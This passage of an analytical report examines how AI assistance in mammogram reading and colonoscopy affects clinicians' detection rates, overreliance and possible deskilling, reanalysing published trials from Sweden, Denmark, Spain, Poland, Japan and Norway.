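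The changes Taib and colleagues recorded were much smaller. On cancers the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. On the AI's false alarms, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. (AuntMinnie reports that the shorter fixations occurred on the missed cancers, but according to the researchers' abstract they occurred on the false alarms.) Hall said that fixations did not change when the AI was right, so the differences are unlikely to come simply from seeing the mammograms a second time.

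These numbers do not establish Taib and colleagues' conclusion that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area, "leading to undetected lesions". A difference of 0.03 fixations per second is about one fewer fixation in half a minute. Its p-value was 0.03, which is weak evidence when researchers compare several measures across several types of case. More importantly, a count of fixations does not show whether the reader ever looked at the cancer.

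Researchers who know where the cancer is can classify misses by how long the radiologist looked at it. *What do experts look at and what do experts find* (Wolfe, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard scheme, which dates from 1978. In a search error, the radiologist never looks at the cancer. In a recognition error, they look at it only briefly. In a decision error, they look for longer and still don't report it. Wolfe and colleagues set the cutoff between a brief and a longer look at half a second, while Gommers and colleagues set it at one second.

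In the 2025 Dutch experiment, the radiologists missed cancers 165 times without AI and 115 times with it. Gommers' percentages translate into approximately these numbers:

| Type of miss | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Search error | 21 | 10 |
| Recognition error | 50 | 24 |
| Decision error | 94 | 81 |

The AI seems to have helped most with cancers that the radiologists would otherwise have overlooked or barely glanced at, and less with cancers they had looked at and dismissed. This reading is tentative because the changes in the shares of the three types are not statistically significant.

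Even without AI, the radiologists had looked at the cancer in nearly nine out of ten misses, and in more than half they had looked for over a second. If the same was true of Taib and colleagues' readers, most of the additional misses probably happened because readers changed their judgement. A reader would notice a doubtful sign, see that the AI had not marked it, and dismiss it. British readers described doing this with CAD when researchers asked them to think aloud.

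The direct test would sort the radiologists' misses in this way for cancers that the AI also missed, with and without its advice. Gommers also recorded radiologists' eye movements in the later experiment with misleading AI results and plans to analyse how the AI's accuracy affected their search.

### One habit, two results

Readers may give more attention and weight to whatever the AI marks, which would explain both the good and the bad results. They would do better when the AI marks the cancer and worse when it doesn't, so their average performance would depend on how often the AI is right.

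Some rough arithmetic shows where the balance lies. In the 2025 Dutch experiment, sensitivity rose by about 6 percentage points for cancers in the very-high-risk category. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, it fell by 32 points for cancers the AI missed. If these figures applied to the same readers, and m is the share of cancers that the AI misses, then:

change in sensitivity = 6 × (1 − m) − 32 × m

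The two effects cancel out when the AI misses about 16% of cancers. Readers would gain about four points overall with an AI that missed 5%, and lose about seven with one that missed 35%, as in Taib and colleagues' test set. The figures come from different products, readers and films, so the break-even point is only an illustration.

In both cases the readers would catch 39% of the AI's misses, compared with 71% if they worked alone. A more accurate AI can therefore turn a loss into a gain without making readers better at catching its errors. Gommers told RSNA that the risk of wrong information is relatively low because AI has matched radiologists in multiple studies. That is a good argument for using AI to help find cancers, but a weaker one for relying on radiologists to find the cancers it misses.

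Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should set their software to miss as few cancers as possible, because readers can dismiss the false alarms. They add that manufacturers should do this without increasing the number of marks, since median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. These aims conflict unless the software improves, because a lower threshold normally produces more marks. Readers also dismissed only some of the false alarms, and even with AI the median reader still recalled about six in ten of the healthy women who had been wrongly flagged.

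The same imbalance appears when a person's whole job is to check the AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, either the AI or a radiologist read each case first, and a second reader made the final decision. The second reading raised the share of cancers found from 84.3% to 90.7% when a radiologist had gone first, but only from 83.6% to 85.2% when the AI had.

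The readers were better at correcting the AI's false alarms than its missed cancers, raising specificity from 71.5% to 79.5%. The AI may have missed cancers that were harder for anyone to see, so the difference in sensitivity is not necessarily automation bias. But the difference still matters to a service that wants a second reader to catch missed cancers.

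## Screening programmes in which AI decides how much humans read

In the experiments described so far, a person examined every mammogram. Some screening programmes now use AI to decide how many people examine each one, and in one Spanish study AI alone examined most women's mammograms.

Screening programmes are interested in AI because it could reduce radiologists' workload. In double reading, two people read every woman's mammograms, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. If software can pick out the mammograms that are almost certainly normal, radiologists can spend less time on them.

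Since November 2021, Copenhagen's programme has used AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Its head, Vejborg (2026), describes the routine in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*. The AI system Transpara gives each examination a risk score. One radiologist reads the low-risk examinations, and two radiologists read all the others with the AI's assistance. If the AI and a single radiologist disagree, the case goes on a list for discussion, and a radiologist always makes the final decision.

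Letting the AI read everything would save more time, but in a simulation on the records of 114,421 Copenhagen women, it led to more false alarms. An earlier version of the software, set to find as many cancers as the radiologists, would have recalled 5,825 healthy women, compared with the 2,107 the radiologists had recalled.

### The Swedish trial

The best evidence on sorting comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report that the AI software, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also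 marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more, but the radiologists were told to switch on the marks only at the end of their reading.

The radiologists could see the overall score while they read, which Hernström and colleagues wanted to create a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should recall fewer healthy women if they know that cancer is very rare at low scores, and miss fewer cancers if they know it is common at high scores. The trial thus used the prevalence effect. This works well when the score is right, but if a woman with cancer gets a low score, only one radiologist reads her images, and that radiologist expects to find no cancer.

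Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines these results with the earlier counts.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
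| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers (from the published rates) | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and sensitivity rose significantly. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but this difference was not significant, and the true effect could be anywhere from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, and it did.

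The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation, because most of the extra cancers found with AI would probably not have come to light before the next screen. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later as interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours, which are worth finding early, but some of the others might never have harmed the woman.

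The radiologists had instructions to recall any woman in the top 1% of risk scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled only 39% of these women. That is good evidence that they could dismiss the AI's false alarms. The totals don't show how often they caught cancers that the AI had scored low.

### Mammograms that nobody reads

The Spanish study went further than MASAI because its AI passed low-risk examinations as normal without any human reading. Two radiologists read the rest with the AI's support. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared this strategy with ordinary double reading in 31,301 women.

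The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. The detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. That comes to about 31 more cancers and 220 more recalls, or roughly six healthy women recalled for each extra cancer. Judging by the double-reading study described earlier, adding a human second reader leads to about as many healthy women being recalled for each extra cancer. Both rates rose with ordinary digital mammograms but stayed stable with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a series of image slices.

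A strategy that leaves two-thirds of mammograms unread can find more cancers only if the extra cancers found with the AI's help in the remaining third outnumber those missed in the unread ones. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives an idea of how many might be missed. The study ran an AI system on the mammograms of 1,254 women with cancer. Of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, only 26 (2.7%) scored 7 or lower, the range that MASAI treated as low risk. A programme that left mammograms in that range unread would have missed those 26 cancers.

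Another 109 cancers in that low range went undetected by the radiologists and appeared later as interval cancers. The radiologists had therefore caught 26 of the 135 cancers that the AI scored as low risk, or 19%. Many of the others were probably not visible yet, so 19% is a poor measure of the radiologists' skill. But it suggests that even two readers find only a minority of the cancers in a low-risk group.

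In Copenhagen, one radiologist still reads each mammogram classed as low-risk, and radiologists found 14 cancers in 53,438 of these examinations. All 14 were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram, which the radiologists could consult but the AI could not. The human check therefore added something, but it took about 3,800 readings to find each cancer, and a health service could reasonably decide to use radiologists' time for something else.

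### General radiologists and specialists

DeepHealth, a company that makes AI software for reading mammograms, has tested a different arrangement in the United States. Axente (2026) describes the study for the company in *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients*. The study covered more than 577,000 mammograms and 95 radiologists. One radiologist reads each mammogram with AI. If the radiologist does not recall the woman for further tests but the AI flags the mammogram as suspicious, the system sends it to an expert for another look.

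Hall (2026) reports in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* that, with this system, the detection rate of 60 general radiologists rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations. Their recall rate also rose, from 9.1% to 10.4%, or about 13 more recalls per 1,000 women for 1.2 more cancers. The detection rate of the 35 breast imaging specialists did not change significantly with AI. They found 4.76 cancers per 1,000 with the system, which was not significantly different from the general radiologists' rate with it.

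These results don't show that AI gives general radiologists the skill of specialists, because some of the extra cancers may be ones that the general radiologist passed over and the expert caught. A hospital group that responded by employing fewer specialists could lose part of what produced the results. The radiologists also knew about the second review, which may have changed how readily they recalled women. Without data on interval cancers, the study can't show how many cancers the system missed.

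### What is left for the reader

Sorting also changes what radiologists see. In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared about 60,000 women screened in Copenhagen before the programme introduced AI with a similar number screened afterwards. The number of readings fell by a third. The detection rate rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, and the recall rate fell from 3.09% to 2.46%.

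Those improvements may not all be due to the AI. The typical gap between screens had grown by nearly five months, which gave tumours more time to develop. The recall rate before the AI was also unusually high compared with the 2.5% that Vejborg reports for the previous screening round. But the change in the radiologists' caseload can still be calculated from the published numbers. The table does the same for the Spanish study and counts only the cancers that screening found.

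| | Readings per 1,000 women | Share of readings with a cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, double reading | 2,000 | 0.7% |
| Copenhagen, one reader for low-risk cases | 1,330 | 1.2% |
| Spain, double reading | 2,000 | 0.6% |
| Spain, no reader for low-risk cases | 730 | 2.0% |

The Copenhagen average combines two very different kinds of work. About half of the readings are now of low-risk examinations, where radiologists find a cancer once in 3,800, compared with once in about 40 in the other half. Bainbridge's worry about attention applies to the low-risk half, because cancers are so rare there. Work in the other half has become more varied and probably more interesting.

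Sorting removes far more normal mammograms than cancers from radiologists' workload. If a Spanish radiologist's workload fell in proportion to the study's total, they would go from reading 5,000 mammograms a year to about 1,800, but would see slightly more cancers than before. The remaining normal mammograms would be those the AI flags as suspicious. It is unclear whether this harms a radiologist's skill. Reading thousands of obviously normal mammograms may teach an experienced radiologist very little, or it may maintain their sense of how much healthy breasts vary, which they need when deciding that something looks wrong.

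A programme could keep each radiologist's workload up by employing fewer radiologists, and rules on minimum reading volumes would encourage this. Each radiologist would then get plenty of practice, and in the Spanish case would see about three times as many cancers as before. But fewer people would be able to take over if the AI failed.

If the AI failed, the prevalence effect might also distort these radiologists' decisions for a while. A radiologist accustomed to one cancer in 50 might recall too many women when the rate dropped to one in 150. Anyone who measured only false alarms could mistake this for lost skill.

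### No test of unaided skill over time

MASAI, the Spanish study and the American one all measure what people and AI achieve together, so their main results can't reveal deskilling.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested mammogram readers' unaided skill before and after AI was introduced. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviewed the evidence on AI and clinical reasoning in 2026 and found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, which was about colonoscopy.

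MASAI comes closest, because its 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read mammograms from the AI group or the control group. They therefore kept reading without AI throughout the trial, and these readings made up 64% of the total. Radiologists in a programme that used AI for every woman would not get this practice, so MASAI's good results may not fully carry over to them.

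The control group also offers a rough check for deskilling, since the same radiologists read its mammograms without AI for 20 months. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, they found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the control group among the trial's first 80,000 participants. Subtracting these early results from the final totals leaves a rate of about 4.5 per 1,000 in the control group among the last 26,000 participants. In the AI group, the rate rose from 6.1 to about 7.

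Deskilling would produce a fall in the control group, but this fall is weak evidence of it. The later figure is based on fewer than 60 cancers, so a drop of this size could easily happen by chance. The trial also has no measurements from before the radiologists began using the AI. A breakdown by date and radiologist would be more informative, and the researchers should have the data to produce one.

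Hernström and colleagues suggest that the AI group improved because the radiologists were learning to work with the software. They add that the radiologists may have come to trust it more, because follow-up tests on recalled women kept confirming its warnings. Radiologists get this confirmation soon after a recall, but they may wait two years to learn that the AI missed a cancer in a woman who was not recalled. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that the team is now studying how AI affects readers' performance.

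England could run the missing study. In November 2026 it launched a £10 million trial of AI in breast screening, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026) at 30 sites (The Citizen, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). Readers at these sites could take a test without AI now and another when the trial ends, and readers elsewhere who had not used AI could be the comparison group.

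### Does lost skill matter if fewer cancers are missed?

A screening service exists to find cancers, and its readers' skill matters only as a means to that. If readers and AI together miss fewer cancers than readers did before, it may seem unimportant that the readers would now do worse alone than they used to.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this objection is. Suppose that 100 women have cancer, and that better overseers catch 57% of the cancers the machine misses while worse overseers catch 39%, whatever the reason for the difference. These rates come from the 2004 British experiment on cancers the computer left unmarked, where the higher rate was for readers without CAD and the lower rate was for readers with it. The example counts only the cancers that both the machine and the reader miss.

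| | Missed by the machine | Catch rate | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older machine, better overseers | 30 | 57% | 13 |
| Newer machine, worse overseers | 10 | 39% | 6 |
| Newer machine after it degrades, worse overseers | 30 | 39% | 18 |
| Newer machine, no reader | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Newer machine after it degrades, no reader | 30 | 0% | 30 |

With the newer machine, six women have a missed cancer instead of 13, even though the overseers are worse. If nobody checked the machine, ten women would have a missed cancer, which is still fewer than 13. The objection is sound as long as the machine works as intended.

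If the newer machine degrades until it misses 30 cancers in 100, it and its overseers together miss 18, five more than the older machine and its better overseers. But the newer machine has to degrade a long way, to missing about 21 in 100, before patients are worse off than they were with the older one. If it switched between missing 10 and missing 30, it would have to spend more than half its time in the worse state to do more harm than good overall.

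The figure of 18 may also be too high. A machine that gets worse will start to miss some easy cancers as well as difficult ones, and readers should catch more of the easy ones. If they caught 75% of the 20 additional misses, which is about the share of all cancers that readers recalled in the British HTA trial, the total would be 11. However, readers would have to look carefully, and a low score might discourage that.

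So a good machine with mediocre overseers will usually do better than a poor machine with good ones, but a health service can have both a good machine and good overseers. Good overseers working with the newer machine would miss about four cancers in the example instead of six, and after the machine degraded they would miss 13 instead of 18. Lost skill therefore deprives two women in 100 of an early diagnosis in normal times and five when the machine has degraded. A service has to weigh that against the cost of keeping its readers in practice.

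### When the machine gets worse

Some AI failures are obvious, such as the software fault in MASAI that left 342 examinations without any AI analysis. Radiologists double-read them in the usual way, which was easy because there were so few. If the AI failed completely, radiologists would have about 80% more readings to do in a programme like MASAI, and nearly three times as many in one like the Spanish study. Even highly skilled readers could not keep up for long if the programme had cut its staff to match the lighter workload. England is already short of radiologists, and the Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* warns that the new trial will not meet the immediate need for more.

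A failure is more worrying when the software still produces a score for every woman but the scores have become less reliable. A new setting can cause this. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography AI did well on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services. The researchers, who were looking for such problems, then ran it live at 12 sites without letting it influence anyone's care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that they had to recalibrate its threshold. MASAI used a single make of X-ray machine and a single AI product, so it didn't test how well the same arrangement would work after a change of equipment.

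Software updates can also change the sorting even if the clinic keeps the same rules. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of one AI model on mammograms from the same screening programme. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would reduce the share of these cancers that go to only one reader from 12.9% to 6.5%.

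That update was an improvement, but not for the interval cancers, since both versions gave the top score to about 45% of them. The software got better at recognising cancers that radiologists were already finding, and in Strigini and colleagues' example that kind of improvement brought little benefit. An update that made the scores worse could just as easily double the number of cancers that depend on a single reader.

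In Copenhagen, the radiologist who reads the low-risk examinations also monitors the AI, because finding more cancers in them would be a warning. The radiologist now finds about one a month. If the AI began to classify three times as many cancers as low-risk, an equally vigilant radiologist would find about three a month, and the programme would probably investigate within a few months.

If the radiologists' catch rate had fallen by half, they would find only one or two cancers a month, which would look like ordinary variation. If nobody read the low-risk examinations, the first sign of a problem would be a rise in interval cancers, which can take two years or more to become clear.

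## Colonoscopy: doctors' detection rates after AI was introduced

No one has yet directly tested for deskilling in breast screening, but researchers in Poland, Japan and Norway have come close to doing so in colonoscopy. An endoscopist, usually a specialist doctor, passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube back, largely to find and remove adenomas before they become cancer. AI systems analyse the live video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth that may or may not be an adenoma.

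Endoscopists are usually assessed by their adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with a high ADR are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the ADR was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it.

The ADR is not the same as sensitivity, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the endoscopist missed. It combines the endoscopist's skill with the health of the patients:

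ADR = share of patients with an adenoma × chance of finding at least one in such a patient

Suppose that 40% of patients have an adenoma and the endoscopist finds one in 70% of those patients. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is then 28%. If it drops to 22%, the endoscopist may now be finding adenomas in only 55% of the patients who have them. Or the endoscopist may still be finding them in 70% of those patients, but only about 31% of the new patients have an adenoma.

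### Four Polish clinics

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had joined a randomised trial of AI in bowel cancer screening. The centres installed the AI in November and December 2021. After that, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others for all patients, including those not being screened.

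The researchers compared diagnostic colonoscopies done in roughly the three months before AI was installed with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the software. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

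| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| ADR | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | No figure given |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | No figure given |
| Colonoscopies that found cancer | 6 | 8 | No figure given |

The ADR without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, but they found them in 145. After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). Only four of the 19 endoscopists had a higher ADR than before.

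The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy also fell, but the fall was not statistically significant. Advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal and more likely to become cancer, were found as often as before. If the endoscopists were missing more growths, the additional ones were probably mostly small. This is only mildly reassuring, because advanced adenomas are rare enough that the confidence interval includes a fall of almost half.

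### Different patients, and more of them

The trial randomised which days had AI after installation, but Budzyń and colleagues compared one season with the next, so this comparison was not randomised. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists time trends, seasonal variation and a changed mix of patients as other possible explanations for the fall.

The mix of patients changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Patients examined without AI in the second period were slightly younger than those in the first (median age 59 instead of 62), which should lower the adenoma detection rate (ADR), but more of them were men, which should raise it.

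The statistical model adjusted for these differences only crudely. It divided patients by age into under 60 and 60 or over, and by reason for the colonoscopy into alarm symptoms and everything else. "Everything else" included routine surveillance, other complaints and the 37% of patients whose reason was unknown. In a Norwegian study described below, endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of surveillance patients but only 30% of patients with symptoms, so the mix of patients in the "everything else" group matters a good deal.

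Still, a shift in the mix of patients would have to be large to produce the whole fall. If the ADRs of surveillance patients and patients with symptoms differed as much in Poland as in Norway, nearly a quarter of all patients would have had to change from one type to the other. The recorded share of surveillance patients rose slightly, from 15.0% to 17.1%. The ADR also fell in all five categories of reason for the examination, although none of those falls was significant by itself. Patients from the waiting list may still have been healthier than earlier patients in the same category.

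Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same product raised the ADR by about 20% in relative terms. If the patients and the doctors' skill had stayed the same, the ADR on days with AI should have been about 34%, but it was 25.3%. Something seems to have lowered detection on days with and without AI. Healthier patients could explain this, as could a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

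Rushed work would also lower detection rates. An endoscopist with a longer list of patients may withdraw the colonoscope faster and see less of the lining. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal times, which Zhou considers an important omission.

Zhou also notes that it is unclear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to colonoscopy without AI. In the earlier period, the four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 colonoscopies, and such similar numbers would be unlikely if each centre had included every eligible case. If each centre supplied about 200 cases, how it chose them could have affected the ADR, and the workload may not have grown as much as the totals did.

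Finally, the ADR over both periods was 25.7%, compared with a target of 35% in the United States. Zhou therefore doubts that the result would apply to American endoscopists.

### The best clinics fell furthest

The published totals make it possible to work out the change at each centre.

| Centre | ADR before AI arrived | ADR afterwards, AI off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
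| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell most where it had been highest. Without Centre 3, the overall fall would have been about 4.5 percentage points and no longer statistically significant. The five female endoscopists also started with a higher ADR and fell further, from 37.5% to 22.4%, compared with a fall from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. The five women accounted for about two-thirds of the drop in detections.

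Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist at the University of Pennsylvania, concludes in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* that the best performers are at the greatest risk of deskilling. Her conclusion resembles the British finding that CAD hurt the best mammogram readers most. Both have the same weakness, regression to the mean, which Budzyń and colleagues mention themselves.

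Luck in the first three months can explain why Centre 3's detection rate fell further than Centre 2's. It less easily explains why the average rate fell, unless the centres as a group had unusually high rates that autumn.

### Lost skill or less effort?

Even if AI caused the fall, it happened very quickly for a loss of skill. The endoscopists averaged about 39 each of the 734 colonoscopies with AI, plus any they did during the familiarisation period and in the screening programme before it stopped. Over the same months they averaged about 34 diagnostic colonoscopies each without AI. Bainbridge's argument that skills fade through lack of use hardly applies to people with decades of experience who were still practising every week.

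Budzyń and colleagues suspect instead that people who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. Such a change could set in within weeks and might disappear just as fast. Missing an adenoma through lack of effort is as bad for the patient as missing it through lack of skill. But a test under observation might not reveal the problem, because the endoscopist would make an effort.

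The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. In an experiment by Joel Troya and colleagues, endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was marking polyps. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, in a letter to the journal, take this to mean that endoscopists wait for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically. But Troya's team measured eye movements while the AI was in use, and this habit could explain the Polish result only if it persisted on days when the AI was off.

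van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, offer a more favourable interpretation that they call "skill reallocation". Endoscopists who can rely on AI to spot polyps may put their effort into exposing more of the lining and judging what they find. That would be a sensible division of labour, provided that hospitals also preserve the ability to work without the AI. But if the Polish endoscopists did redirect their effort, it brought no visible benefit in adenomas found, since they found them less often with AI than they had without it a few months earlier.

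Levartovsky and Kopylov also discuss sessile serrated lesions, growths that can become cancer but look quite different from ordinary adenomas. The Polish ADR did not count them. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that deskilling could be worse for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They also agree with another correspondent, Kyle Lam, that the effect on less experienced endoscopists needs study.

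The reply is more cautious than the researchers' first statements. Budzyń and Romańczyk had said that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior", according to The Hospitalist. In the reply, they describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real. News coverage has not always been as cautious. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, writes that the study shows how quickly AI can erode human abilities, although Mori says in the same article that more studies are needed to confirm this.

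### Three years at a Japanese centre

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists for much longer and found no decline. From January 2021 to December 2023, their centre put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room, so the endoscopists kept working both with and without AI. After many exclusions, the researchers matched each patient examined with AI to a similar patient examined without it, which left 2,356 in each group.

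They tracked performance with cumulative-sum analysis, which keeps a running score for each endoscopist or group. In a simple version with a target ADR of 25%, each colonoscopy that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 to the score and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.25. An endoscopist who finds adenomas in exactly a quarter of patients stays around zero. One who finds them in 30 of the first 100 patients reaches +5:

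30 × 0.75 − 70 × 0.25 = +5

If the same endoscopist finds adenomas in only 20 of the next 100 colonoscopies, the score drops back to zero. On the chart, a line that climbs steadily means a steady adenoma detection rate above the target, a line that gets steeper means the rate is improving, and a line that flattens or turns down would be a sign of deskilling.

Okumura and colleagues divided the endoscopists into high detectors, whose ADR had been at least 25% before AI, and low detectors. In colonoscopies without AI, the high detectors' curves became steeper and the low detectors' curves did not change significantly, so neither group got worse. The high detectors' result is all the more impressive because regression to the mean should have lowered their rates.

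An editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, overstates the result when it calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI does not deskill endoscopists. Every endoscopist in the study was exposed to AI, so nobody knows how much they would have improved over the three years without it. If they would have improved more, AI slowed their learning even though their performance never fell. The editorial does note that the study covers a single centre and that some of the researchers had helped to develop the AI system. It also contrasts the result with the decline in the Polish study, which it describes as greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but the Polish study included no inexperienced ones.

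### More cancers in the rooms without AI

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that in the supplementary data, the group examined without AI had more large adenomas, more adenomas with high-grade abnormalities and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. They suggest that AI may draw endoscopists' attention away from dangerous growths and toward trivial ones. If so, ADR could rise while protection against cancer gets worse.

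In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team confirmed the differences but pointed out that the numbers were small (31 cancers found without AI and 16 with it). The cancers averaged about 2 cm in diameter, so endoscopists would be unlikely to need AI to see them. The team therefore thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching did not capture.

Some percentages in the reply don't match its counts if each group had 2,356 patients. The reply gives the rate of high-grade adenomas as 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, but the counts are 79 and 72, which would be nearly equal rates in groups of that size. It gives the cancer rate without AI as 1.8%, but 31 cancers in 2,356 patients would be 1.3%. All four percentages would fit totals of about 1,700 without AI and 2,400 with it, which could be numbers of growths instead of patients. AI finds more small growths,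 so the dangerous ones would make up a smaller share of the total even if nobody missed any.

That would explain away the difference in high-grade adenomas but not the difference in cancers, where a split of 31 to 16 between groups of equal size would arise by chance about three times in 100. Unequal groups are a likelier explanation than distraction, because it is hard to believe that distraction made endoscopists miss as many as half of all tumours of that size. Unequal groups would also weaken Okumura and colleagues' findings. If the patients in the rooms without AI had more disease, and increasingly so over the three years, the extra disease could have hidden a decline in unaided skill.

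The reply adds that studies of deskilling have differed too much in period, population and method to allow firm conclusions. Besides the Polish study, it cites Takasu and colleagues' (2025) retrospective study of AI's benefits and drawbacks in colonoscopy and Orzeszko and colleagues' (2025) study of trainees.

### After the AI was taken away

The Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), covered 5,013 colonoscopies by thirteen endoscopists at three clinics, who worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's national registry uses this measure as a stand-in for the ADR because it does not require laboratory results. Yuichi Mori was also one of the senior researchers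 on the Polish study.

Six of the endoscopists had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. Their detection rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The odds ratio for the last period compared with the first was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The seven less experienced endoscopists improved while they had the AI, but after its removal their adjusted results were about the same as at the start.

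For the experienced group, the confidence interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but not a smaller one. At the bottom of the interval, their detection rate would have fallen from 28% to about 23%.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. If AI makes endoscopists less attentive rather than less able, the effect could wear off once they know they will be working without it. The Polish situation is more relevant to most hospitals, which may well lose AI for a morning but are unlikely to stop using it for months.

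The Norwegian study might also have found nothing for less interesting reasons. AI did not improve the experienced endoscopists' detection even while it was on, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have disliked using it. If they paid little attention to it, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it. The registry's measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, which AI helps with most and which endoscopists would perhaps be first to stop noticing for themselves.

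The Norwegian study had no comparison group that went without AI throughout, and individual detection rates varied widely. Between the first and last periods, rates rose for three of the six experienced endoscopists, in one case from 14% to 28%, and fell for the other three.

### A gain across the Veterans Affairs hospitals

The largest study of AI in colonoscopy had a proper comparison group but did not measure unaided skill. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at the US Veterans Health Administration. The agency installed AI at 42 randomly selected facilities between October 2022 and February 2023, and another 97 facilities served as controls.

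| | ADR before | ADR after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 facilities with AI | 50.7% | 54.9% | +4.2 |
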